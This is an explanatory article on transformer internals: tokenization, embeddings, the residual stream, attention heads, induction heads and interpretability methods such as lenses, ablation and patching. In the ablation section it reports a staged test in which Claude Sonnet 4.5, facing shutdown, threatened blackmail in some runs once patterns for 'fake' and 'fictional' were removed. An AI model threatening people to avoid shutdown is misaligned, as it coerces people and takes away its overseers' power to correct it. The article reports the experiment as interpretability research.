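# How a transformer language model turns a prompt into text, one token at a time

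## What a language model takes in, stores and returns

A language model is a computer program that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large neural networks, which perform a great many simple arithmetic operations controlled by numbers learned from data rather than set by a programmer. Nearly all use a design called the transformer, introduced in 2017.

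Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the idea with the phrase "So long and thanks for". Their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If "all" becomes the next word, the model runs again on the longer phrase and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. By repeating this step, a program that predicts text can also write it, one piece at a time.

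A more demanding prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The right continuation is 8. Getting there depends on the fact that the animal is a spider, and the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so whatever connects webs to 8 must lie in the numbers the model computes in between. The prompt comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In outline, a transformer handles it like this:

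1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an integer.
2. A lookup table replaces each integer with a vector, a list of numbers. The model now has one vector for each position in the sequence.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the vector at each position separately.
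4. The model turns the vector at the last position (here the position of "is") into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
5. A selection rule picks one token, often the most probable one.
6. The chosen token goes on the end of the text and the computation runs again, until the choice falls on a special token that marks the end of the response.

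The number of layers ranges from 12 to 96 or more, according to the previous year's draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025), *Speech and Language Processing*.

A forward pass is one run from input tokens to scores, and it produces only a score for each candidate token. The ordinary software around the model chooses a token, adds it to the text and stops generation. Separate software also does the work when an assistant searches the web or uses a calculator. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the model writes a search command as part of its output, and another program carries it out. The input is usually longer than what the user typed, because chat software puts a system prompt in front of it without showing it to the user. This prompt is a set of standing instructions, and Claude's runs to thousands of tokens.

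### Weights and activations

A running model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which are the same for every user and every prompt. Llama 3.1 405B is named for its 405 billion parameters, a term that covers the weights and some additive constants called biases, and its developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens. The model computes the activations afresh from the weights and the current text. For example, the entry for "webs" in the lookup table consists of weights, while the vector at the position of "webs" ten layers up is an activation and also reflects the words before "webs".

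Replacing "webs" with "nests" changes the activations at that position and at all later ones. Earlier activations stay the same because information in these models flows only from left to right. The weights do not change either. Jurafsky and Martin conclude that a model can pick up a new task from examples in a prompt, but that what it picks up exists only in the text and the activations and is lost when the conversation ends.

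Anyone with a copy of the weights can print every number of both sorts, but seeing them explains very little by itself. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain and an electrode on every neuron, and still being unable to predict how the brain will respond to something new.

### Vectors, dot products and softmax

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (2, 1). If the vectors are short, a reader can do the arithmetic with pencil and paper. Vectors in real models have from several hundred to tens of thousands of entries, and each can be thought of as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Training tends to place tokens with related meanings near one another. In a picture that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, "sweet" is closer to "honey" and "candy" than to "fried".

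The dot product of two vectors is the number you get by multiplying the entries in matching positions and adding the results. For example, the dot product of (2, 1) and (3, 4) is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in opposite directions, so transformers use it to score how well two vectors match. The score is a loose measure, because doubling the length of either vector also doubles the score. Multiplying a vector by a matrix, a rectangular grid of weights, takes the dot product of the vector with each column. The last step of a forward pass multiplies a vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token in the vocabulary. The dot product with each column is that token's logit.

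Logits can be any numbers, negative ones included, so they cannot serve as probabilities directly. Softmax raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

probability of token i = e^(score of i) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with scores 1 and 0. Softmax raises e to each score, giving 2.718 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 3.718, to get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 2 and 0 give 0.88 and 0.12. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so even an absurd continuation has a small chance of being selected unless the selection rule excludes it.

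### The residual stream

The vector at each position has a name of its own, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers add to this vector and do not overwrite it. For a single layer:

h_new = h_old + attention output + feed-forward output

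Written this way, the formula hides an order that matters. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, spell it out in two lines, which in simplified notation are:

h_mid = h_old + attention(h_old and the vectors at earlier positions)

h_new = h_mid + feed-forward(h_mid)

The feed-forward step works on the sum after attention has already contributed to it. An invented model with one layer and vectors of two numbers shows the difference this makes. Suppose that the vector at the last position of the spider prompt starts as (1, 0), and that attention brings in (0, 2) from earlier words. The running sum is now (1, 2). Let the feed-forward rule be: halve the second number, then output that amount in the first place and its negative in the second. The output is (1, −1) and the new vector is (2, 1). If the unembedding column for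 "8" is (1, 0) and the column for "6" is (0, 1), the logits are 2 and 1, and softmax gives "8" a probability of 0.73. Had the feed-forward step worked on the old vector (1, 0) instead, it would have output (0, 0). The final vector would have been (1, 2), and the toy model would have favored "6" by the same margin. (Real layers also rescale the vector before each of the two steps, and real feed-forward steps include a function that is not a simple multiple of its input.)

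Because each step adds its output to the vector, one can split a logit into contributions from the original vector and from each step, as Ferrando and colleagues do for whole models. In the toy case, the score of 2 for "8" consists of 1 from the original vector, 0 from attention and 1 from the feed-forward step. The split is exact but easy to misread, because it counts only direct contributions. Attention added nothing directly to the score for "8", but the feed-forward step could not have added its 1 without attention's output.

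Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. It would look up the vector for the current token and convert it directly into scores, so the best it could learn is which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". On the spider prompt, it could use only the word "is". Everything that depends on legs or webs has to come from what the layers add. An addition stays in the sum for the layers above it unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. The paper reports hints that some components do this.

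### How the weights come about

Training begins with random weights. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes enormous quantities of existing text, much of it from the web. At each token, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. Quanta Magazine puts the number of repetitions in the trillions. The pretrained model continues text well but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, replied "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Developers therefore continue the training, first on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then use pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and adjust the weights to make the preferred answer more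 probable and the rejected one less probable. In a further stage, the model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and training raises the probability of attempts that earn a reward.

This history bears on the common description of language models as next-token predictors. Jurafsky and Martin apply the description to everything a model does, from pretraining to answering questions. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) accepts that it is not wrong but objects that it covers only the form of the output. Pretraining makes tokens from existing text more probable. Training on rewarded attempts does the same for tokens that the model itself produced on the way to a success, so there is no existing text for it to predict. McGoldrick compares two chess programs. One has learned from grandmaster games and predicts the move a grandmaster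 would make. The other has explored every possible game and picks the move most likely to win, and it would be odd to call that a prediction of anyone's move.

The argument is conceptual, and no language model closely resembles the idealized second chess program, partly because reward training starts from pretrained weights, but the distinction seems right. After pretraining alone, a probability of 0.73 for "8" is an estimate of how often text like this continues with "8". After training on preferences and rewards, the same figure is how often the model will write "8" if the selection rule follows its probabilities, and it need not match the frequencies in any body of text. The term "next-token predictor" describes the output of each forward pass, but it doesn't specify what training has rewarded or what happens between input and output.

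### Reading, removing and replacing activations

Researchers can study what happens between input and output through the model's activations, most simply by reading them. A lens converts a vector from a middle layer into a ranking of vocabulary tokens. On the spider prompt, a lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. A probe is a small separate model that learns to detect a property from the activations, such as whether a sentence mentions France.

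Such readings can mislead. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on interpretability methods points out that if most of the training examples about France also mention Paris, the probe may have learned to detect Paris instead. Even an accurate reading shows only that the information is present, not that any later step uses it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such unused information to a scoreboard, which tracks a game accurately without affecting it.

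To find out whether an activation matters, researchers have to change it. In ablation, they remove part of the activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and let the rest of the forward pass continue. Anthropic used this method on a staged scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, comes across evidence that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. Without ablation, the model never blackmailed anyone, and a lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while it processed the emails. When the researchers removed the patterns associated with those words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. This is evidence that the patterns had contributed to the good behavior, but ablation can also do general damage, so careful researchers compare the result with the effect of removing something unrelated.

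An ablation that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the component can still matter in normal operation. Quanta Magazine describes models in which several independent groups of components do the same job, and cases of "self-repair", in which other components take over the function of the one that researchers have switched off.

Activation patching replaces an activation, whereas ablation deletes it. In the basic version, researchers record some activations while the model runs on one prompt, then insert them at the corresponding place in a run on a second prompt. A narrower version swaps one concept for another and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Patching is a more specific test than ablation because researchers can predict a particular new answer, while ablation may only make the output worse. In one of Anthropic's experiments, the model had to think of a sport and then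 name it. Just before the answer, a lens showed "Soccer". The researchers subtracted the soccer pattern and added an equally strong rugby pattern, and the model answered "Rugby", which showed that the pattern affected the answer and didn't only record it.

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows most clearly the difference between a representation being present and being used. The researchers gave the model short passages, one of them in Spanish, with four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), say whether the passage switches language partway through, or simply continue the text. Across eight passages, the name of the language was readable at similar rates in all four tasks. The researchers then replaced the pattern for the true language with the pattern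 for another. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model named the language as French, and its famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. However, its answer about the language switch stayed the same, and it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A representation of the language other than the one the lens had picked out must have guided that continuation.

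## Turning the prompt into vectors

The patching experiments above changed vectors in the middle of a model. The vectors that enter the first layer are produced much more simply. A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, and the model looks up each token's vector in a table.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which began as a way of compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted it to text. The procedure starts from single characters, counts every pair of neighbors within a word, merges the commonest pair into a new symbol, and repeats. On a training text of three words, "low lower lowest", it runs as follows (leaving out an end-of-word symbol that the paper adds):

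| Merge | Commonest pair | Count | Text afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | l o w / l o w e r / l o w e s t |
| 1 | l + o | 3 | lo w / lo w e r / lo w e s t |
| 2 | lo + w | 3 | low / low e r / low e s t |
| 3 | low + e | 2 | low / lowe r / lowe s t |

In the first round, "o + w" also occurs three times, and the tie goes to the pair that comes first. After the third merge, every remaining pair occurs only once, so the example stops. The vocabulary now has ten entries, seven letters and three merged symbols, and the text has shrunk from 14 symbols to 6. Developers set the size of a real vocabulary by choosing the number of merges.

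To tokenize new text, the program applies the merges in the order it learned them. It splits "slower" into "s", "lowe" and "r". The splits depend on frequencies in the training text, not on grammar. Real tokenizers are trained on far more text, so common words usually end up as single tokens. Many start from the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, and can therefore represent any string. A space usually belongs to the token after it, so "low" at the start of a text and " low" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens with unrelated integers.

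Vocabularies usually hold 30,000 to 300,000 tokens (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Bolmo*). A larger vocabulary splits the same text into fewer tokens, so the model processes fewer positions and runs fewer forward passes when writing. But the model also needs more weights for its tables and has more candidates to score at each step, and the average token appears less often in training.

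The best vocabulary size is hard to determine. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) examines bits per byte, a common measure for comparing models with different tokenizers. It is the number of tokens per byte of text multiplied by the number of bits per token. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly, so a token takes 15 bits with a vocabulary of 32,000 and 18 bits with one of 262,144, but the larger vocabulary needs fewer tokens. For untrained models, bits per byte was lowest on English web text with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. The minimum was at 504 on Hindi and 117,000 on Russian, and none appeared on Chinese up to 1.05 million. These minimums are not recommended sizes, because they show only that the measure favors some tokenizers before training. The paper also compares 85 trained models with different tokenizers. Their bits per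 byte had almost no correlation with scores on a grammar test (+0.02) and only a weak one with scores on mathematics problems (−0.30).

### Marking the turns of a chat

The vocabulary also contains special tokens that do not come from merges. Chat software uses them to join the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier replies into one sequence. Each turn begins with a marker and a label for the speaker (system, user or assistant) and ends with another marker. The sequence ends with the opening of an assistant turn, so that the most likely continuation is a reply. Each model family has its own template, and a model can perform worse if the software uses the wrong one.

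Well-designed software does not convert typed characters into these tokens, so a user who types out the name of a system marker gets ordinary tokens. Inside the model, however, a marker is an integer with its own vector, like any other token. The architecture doesn't give the system's turn more authority than the user's, and any difference in how the model treats them comes from training.

### The embedding table

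The embedding table has one row of weights for each token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 128,256 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so its table holds 128,256 × 4,096, or about 525 million, weights. The lookup involves no arithmetic. If a token's integer is 500, the model copies row 500.

The first vector therefore depends only on the token's identity. "Webs" starts from the same 4,096 numbers in a sentence about spiders and in one about deception. Training fits the row to the token's uses in general, but the layers have to determine which use applies in a given sentence.

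### Supplying the order

Apart from differences in capitals and spaces, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same rows of the embedding table. Attention compares vectors by dot products, which do not depend on the vectors' positions in the sequence. The model still gets some information about order because information flows only from left to right, but *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) treats an explicit position signal as necessary in practice. It names rotary position encoding as the most common method for the usual forms of attention.

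Inside an attention step, the model computes a query and a key from each position's vector. The dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key determines how strongly the first position draws on the earlier one. Rotary encoding divides the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position in the sequence.

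Suppose that queries and keys have only two numbers, that both start as (1, 0), and that the angle is 30 degrees per position.

- At position 5 the query turns by 150 degrees and becomes (−0.87, 0.50). At position 3 the key turns by 90 degrees and becomes (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.50.
- At position 12 the query turns by 360 degrees and is back at (1, 0). At position 10 the key turns by 300 degrees and becomes (0.50, −0.87). Their dot product is again 0.50.

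Both pairs are two positions apart, so in both cases the arrows end up 60 degrees apart. The identity in *CRoPE* (2026) covers the general case. If R_m is the rotation for position m, the dot product of a query q at position m with a key k at position n is

(R_m q) · (R_n k) = q · (R_(n−m) k)

Only the difference n − m remains. The content of the query and key still matters, and rotation does not change their lengths.

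At 30 degrees per position, a distance of 14 would look the same as a distance of 2, because twelve steps make a full circle. Real models avoid this by turning different pairs at different speeds. Pair ℓ, counting from 0, turns by b^(−2ℓ/d) radians per position, where d is the length of the query and b is a constant. If b is 10,000 and d is 128, the first pair turns by about 57 degrees per position, while the last takes about 54,000 positions to complete a circle.

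The rotation happens inside attention. It applies directly to queries and keys, as *Translution* (2025) explains, and leaves the vector from the embedding table unchanged. Some older models, such as GPT-2, instead add a position vector to the token's vector before the first layer.

### How tokenization goes wrong

In the best-known failure, even the largest models used to answer "two" when users asked how many Rs there are in "strawberry". A token's integer contains no letters, so a model has to learn from its training text how each token is spelled. It also has to learn this separately for variants with a capital or a leading space. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) tries to remove this inefficiency by adding spelling information to the token's vector. Models of up to 800 million parameters with this addition did better on spelling and on standard benchmarks, and could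 count the Rs in "strawberry".

Ordinary models learn a good deal of spelling. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B correctly spelled out 94% of single tokens and Amber-6.7B 59%, though each model was tested on tokens from its own vocabulary. All the models in the study were more accurate on the first letter than on later ones.

Counting seems to be a separate difficulty. On *CharBench* (2025), a test of counting and locating characters, models averaged 50.3%. Accuracy on the counting tasks depended more on how often the character occurred than on how the tokenizer split the word. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), models counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of ordinary items, although each string took about four times as many tokens. Random strings are also easier to tell apart, which may have helped. In *Repeated-Token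 Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Venkatesh studied lists in which one word repeats. A probe could read the correct count from the residual stream, but a feed-forward step late in the model overwrote it with a fixed wrong answer. Tokenization therefore doesn't explain every wrong count, though a model that doesn't know a word's letters can hardly count them reliably.

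Much of the detailed evidence comes from small or older models. For instance, the models that scored near chance in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) belong to the Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Models that reason in writing can also get around the problem by writing the letters out separately before counting them.

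Numbers cause a different problem because plain byte-pair encoding can split similar numbers differently. It might split 1234 into "12" and "34" but 1235 into "123" and "5", depending on which strings were common in the tokenizer's training text. The model then has to add numbers whose tokens don't line up by place value. Many newer tokenizers use a fixed rule, splitting numbers into single digits or groups of up to three. Grouping from the left is consistent, but a token's place value still depends on the length of the number, since 1234 becomes "123" and "4" while 12345 becomes "123" and "45".

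Text in other languages often takes more tokens than the same content in English, because developers fit the fixed-size vocabulary to mostly English text. Minixhofer and colleagues explain that a standard model spends the same amount of computation on every token. A sentence with twice as many tokens takes twice as many forward passes to generate, fills the context sooner, and costs the user twice as much if the provider charges by the token. Larger vocabularies can reduce the gap but may not close it.

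Some tokens hardly ever occur in a model's training text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) links this to training the tokenizer separately from the model, on different data. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's data to enter the vocabulary but be almost absent from the model's data. The token's row in the embedding table then gets little useful training.

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 12% and 20% of tokens failed at least one test. This definition of a faulty token is broad, since 15% to 29% of the failures were in counting alone. The tokenizer is also not the only cause, because two Llama 3.1 models share a vocabulary, but the 8-billion-parameter model failed on 17% of it and the 70-billion-parameter model on 12%. In one example, a model asked about "fortawesome",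 an icon library, described a fort-building game, but it answered correctly when the name was written "fort awesome". The researchers replaced each faulty token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string. This repaired 85% of the failures on average without changing any weights, so the models could often handle the same text when it was split differently. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of such tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, so the problem evidently persists, although these reports don't measure how common it is.

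### Models that work on bytes

A more radical remedy is to drop the learned vocabulary and give the model bytes. The embedding table then needs only about 256 rows, but the input sequence is longer because a typical token covers around four bytes.

In *Byte Language Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained byte-level and token-level transformers with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. On a test of manipulating words and letters, the byte models scored over 99% at every size and the token models scored 70% to 81%, which is good evidence that tokenization limits this skill. The byte models also predicted text better than token models with the same number of parameters, but worse than token models trained with the same amount of computation. Their advantage at equal size seems to come mostly from the extra computation that longer sequences require, since a token model that ran its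 layers four times closed most of the gap.

The byte models had also formed something like tokens of their own. When one of them copied a string of words without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of the words. The researchers averaged the vectors over groups of about four bytes in 7 of the model's 28 layers, and its performance barely changed. The same averaging made a token-level model perform much worse.

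Other designs group the bytes within the model. A small network combines neighboring bytes into patches, the main layers process one vector per patch, and another small network uses the results to predict bytes. The model in Hwang and Wang's *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) learns where to place the patch boundaries, and it matched a token-based transformer twice its size. Minixhofer and colleagues converted an existing token-based model, Olmo 3 7B, into a byte-based one, Bolmo 7B, with less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. Bolmo was much better than the original at tasks involving characters and remained competitive on other tasks. Even so, Minixhofer and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that all leading language models still relied on subword tokens.

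### Whether different prompts give different vectors

Several of the steps in a transformer can lose information by turning different inputs into the same output, but the model as a whole almost never does this to prompts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for models whose weights start from random values and are adjusted by ordinary training for any finite number of steps. With probability one, no two different prompts within the context length give the same final vector at the last position. A mapping that never gives two different inputs the same output is called injective.

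An invented model with a single weight, w, illustrates the argument. Let one prompt produce the number w and another produce w². The two outputs are equal only if w is exactly 0 or 1, and a random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of hitting either. For a real transformer, the proof goes like this:

1. The distance between two prompts' final vectors is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper.
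2. It isn't zero everywhere, because one can construct weights that separate the prompts. If they differ in the last token, the weights can pass that token's vector through unchanged. If they differ earlier, an attention head can bring in the first token that differs.
3. There are finitely many possible prompts, so the weights that make any two of them collide still have no volume in total. A random starting point misses them.
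4. A training step cannot squeeze a region with volume into a set with none, so training does not create collisions.

The researchers also looked for collisions in six trained models, counting two vectors as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other. They compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. In a further test, they added every possible next token to each of ten prompts with very similar vectors and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs.

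One can work backwards from the vectors to the text. At the first position, the researchers' algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces the recorded vector, then does the same at the next position. It recovered all 100 test prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small's vectors. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search and recovered up to 97.5% of 10-token prompts exactly. Both methods need the vectors at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to recover the prompt from that vector. Nikolaou and colleagues seem right to conclude that, for privacy purposes, a company that stores these vectors is in effect storing what the user wrote.

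The proof assumes the model's numbers have unlimited precision, but computers round them, which can give different prompts the same vector. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and choosing one of 128,256 tokens takes about 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, so some prompts must share a vector, though nearly all of these prompts would be gibberish. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no such collisions among sampled prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits.

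Two distinct vectors can differ by too little to affect the next token, or in a way that no later step uses. The theorem also holds before training, when the weights are random, so distinct vectors are not evidence that a model has learned anything about the prompts.

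## How attention carries information between positions

After the lookup, the vector at "is" in the spider prompt contains no information about legs or webs. Attention has to bring it in, because no other step in a standard transformer moves information between positions.

An attention step consists of many units called heads, which run in parallel. Each head computes a weighted average of content from the current and earlier positions. After one more transformation, the model adds the result to the residual stream at the current position.

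### One head, step by step

A head needs something to search with, something to match the search against, and some content to pass on. Jurafsky and Martin derive all of these from the vector x_i at position i by multiplying it by three separate matrices of weights:

- query: q_i = x_i W_Q
- key: k_i = x_i W_K
- value: v_i = x_i W_V

In the original transformer, x_i had 512 entries and the query, key and value had 64 each, so a single head works with only part of the information at a position. For position i, the head does the following:

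1. It computes a score for every position j, which is q_i · k_j / √d. Here d is the number of entries in a query. (With rotary encoding, the model rotates the query and key first.)
2. It replaces the scores of all later positions with minus infinity. This is the causal mask.
3. It applies softmax, which turns the scores into weights a_ij that add up to 1.
4. It multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results: head_i = sum of a_ij v_j.
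5. It multiplies head_i by a fourth matrix, the output projection W_O. This gives a vector as long as x_i, and the model adds it to the residual stream at position i.

In an invented example, a head of width 4 at the third position of a text has the query (2, 0, 1, 1), and the keys at the three positions are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The dot products are 4, 0 and 2. Dividing them by √4 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Softmax raises e to each score, giving 7.39, 1 and 2.72, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The resulting weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24.

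Suppose the first two entries of the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and all other entries are zero. The first entry of the output is 0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91 and the second is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. The head has mostly copied the value from the first position, with some of the third mixed in.

Without the division by √d, the weights would have been 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. Vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products, so in a head of realistic width softmax would often put almost all the weight on one position. Jurafsky and Martin explain that very large scores also cause numerical problems and weaken the signal that training uses to adjust the model's parameters.

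Without the mask, a fourth token whose key has a dot product of 10 with the same query, or 5 after scaling, would take 93% of the weight. The mask sets its score to minus infinity, so its weight is exactly zero and the other three weights stay the same. The mask is essential in training because the model predicts the next token at every position in parallel and could otherwise copy the answer from the position to the right. The mask also prevents later text from changing the keys and values of earlier positions, so software can keep them in a key-value cache.

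The mask also hides later words that could clarify an earlier one. Jurafsky and Martin compare "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" with the same sentence ending in "too wide". The last word determines whether "it" refers to the chicken or the road, but the vector at "it" cannot contain information from that word. It can at best represent both candidates, and any correction has to happen at a later position.

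### Why there are many heads

A head produces one weighted average per position. If a verb needs information about both its subject and the word just before it, a single head could give each half the weight, but it would then add a blend of the two values. Two heads, each with its own matrices, can bring in the two pieces separately. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its two open-weight models, lists 128 heads in each of 61 layers for the larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which makes 7,808 in total.

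The four matrices of a head do two jobs. Ferrando and colleagues combine them in pairs to make this visible:

W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ (where the head looks)

W_OV = W_V W_O (what it copies)

The ᵀ means that the rows and columns of W_K are swapped. The first product determines the weights, and the second determines what a position contributes at a given weight. Training can change either product without changing the other. For instance, two heads might both attend from "is" to "webs" with identical weights, while one copies the information that the word is plural and the other copies its connection with spiders.

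A head can also change which positions another head attends to. *Understanding LLMs* describes a circuit that researchers at Redwood Research worked out in 2022. The prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". One group of heads attends from the second "John" to the first and records the repetition. A second group carries this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of a third group so that they give less weight to both occurrences of "John". The third group then copies the remaining name. The second group doesn't copy "Mary" itself, but without it the third group would not favor "Mary" over "John".

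### Induction heads

The best-known example of heads working together is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. Given "A B … A", it predicts B. For example, if each word is one token, it predicts "Quill" after "Ada Quill met Ada". The mechanism needs two heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. The vector at "Quill" now encodes separately that the token is "Quill" and that "Ada" came before it.

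The second is the induction head itself. Its query depends on the current token, and its keys depend on the record that the first head left. At the final "Ada", the match looks like this:

| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Matches the query "Ada"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | none | no |
| 2 | Quill | Ada | yes |
| 3 | met | Quill | no |
| 4 | Ada | met | no |

If position 2 has a scaled score of 5 and every other position has a score of 0, position 2 receives 98% of the weight. Its value vector encodes "Quill", and the output projection turns that into a vector that raises the logit for "Quill".

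The mechanism needs at least two layers, because in the first layer the key at "Quill" comes from that token's own row in the embedding table, which has no information about the token before it. The mechanism works even on tokens that never occurred together in training, because it relies on a match within the prompt rather than on a stored fact about Ada.

*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a standard way to find induction heads and traces the method to work by Elhage and colleagues in 2021 and Olsson and colleagues in 2022. Researchers give the model a sequence of 1,000 common tokens twice in a row. For each token in the second copy, they record how much attention weight a head puts on the token that followed the same token in the first copy. The average of these weights is the head's induction score. A score near 1 means that, throughout the second copy, the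 head puts almost all its attention on those tokens.

Many researchers regard induction heads as a key mechanism of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern or task from the prompt. Experiments since 2025 support the narrower claim that these heads help a model copy repeated sequences. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports scores between 0.87 and 0.98 for the best induction head in each of eight small open models, against about 0.01 for a random head. Removing the top head impaired the copying of repeated sequences, but removing the feed-forward block of the same layer did as much damage or more. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the feed-forward block. The comparison shows that the head can't do the copying alone, but it doesn't show that the block does it, because removing a whole block is a much cruder operation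 than removing one head.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of removing all induction heads from models that had to predict artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance performance, while a model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. The paper also notes that the simple copying rule is limited because a word like "the" or "San" is followed by many different words even within one text.

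The effect of removing attention heads also depends on the task. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing more than three induction heads effectively disabled a model's detection of the target patterns, but that the model could partly compensate when the repetition was in meaning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that the prompt's examples demonstrate. Removing function-vector heads did more harm to learning from a few examples, while removing induction heads did more harm to predicting tokens late in a text, where there is more earlier material to copy.

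Induction heads therefore seem important for reusing what a text already contains, but they seem to explain only part of how a model learns a new task from examples. It is uncertain how far this applies to the largest models, because much of the causal evidence comes from models with at most a few billion parameters.

### Attention sinks and gates

Softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, even when no earlier position contains anything the head could use. In most trained transformers, a head in this situation puts its weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, where the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer.

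Weight on the opening token can serve as an off switch for the head. If we add an opening token with a scaled score of 4 and a value of zero to the worked example above, it takes 83% of the weight, since e⁴ is 54.6. The head's output shrinks from (0.91, 0.33) to (0.15, 0.06), while the proportions among the other three positions stay the same. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) makes the general point that the weight on the sink works as an implicit gate on the head.

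Models come to depend on this arrangement. To save memory on long texts, software can keep only a sliding window of recent keys and values. Rizwan and colleagues describe an experiment in which this worked until the first few tokens dropped out of the window, and then the quality of the predictions collapsed. Keeping the first four tokens in addition to the window restored it.

Gated attention gives the head a proper off switch. In the version that *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses, the model multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

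gated output = σ(x_i W_g) × head_i

W_g is another set of learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gate acts after softmax and does not directly change the attention weights. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, such gates cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. When all heads used the same gate, it fell only to 30.1%.

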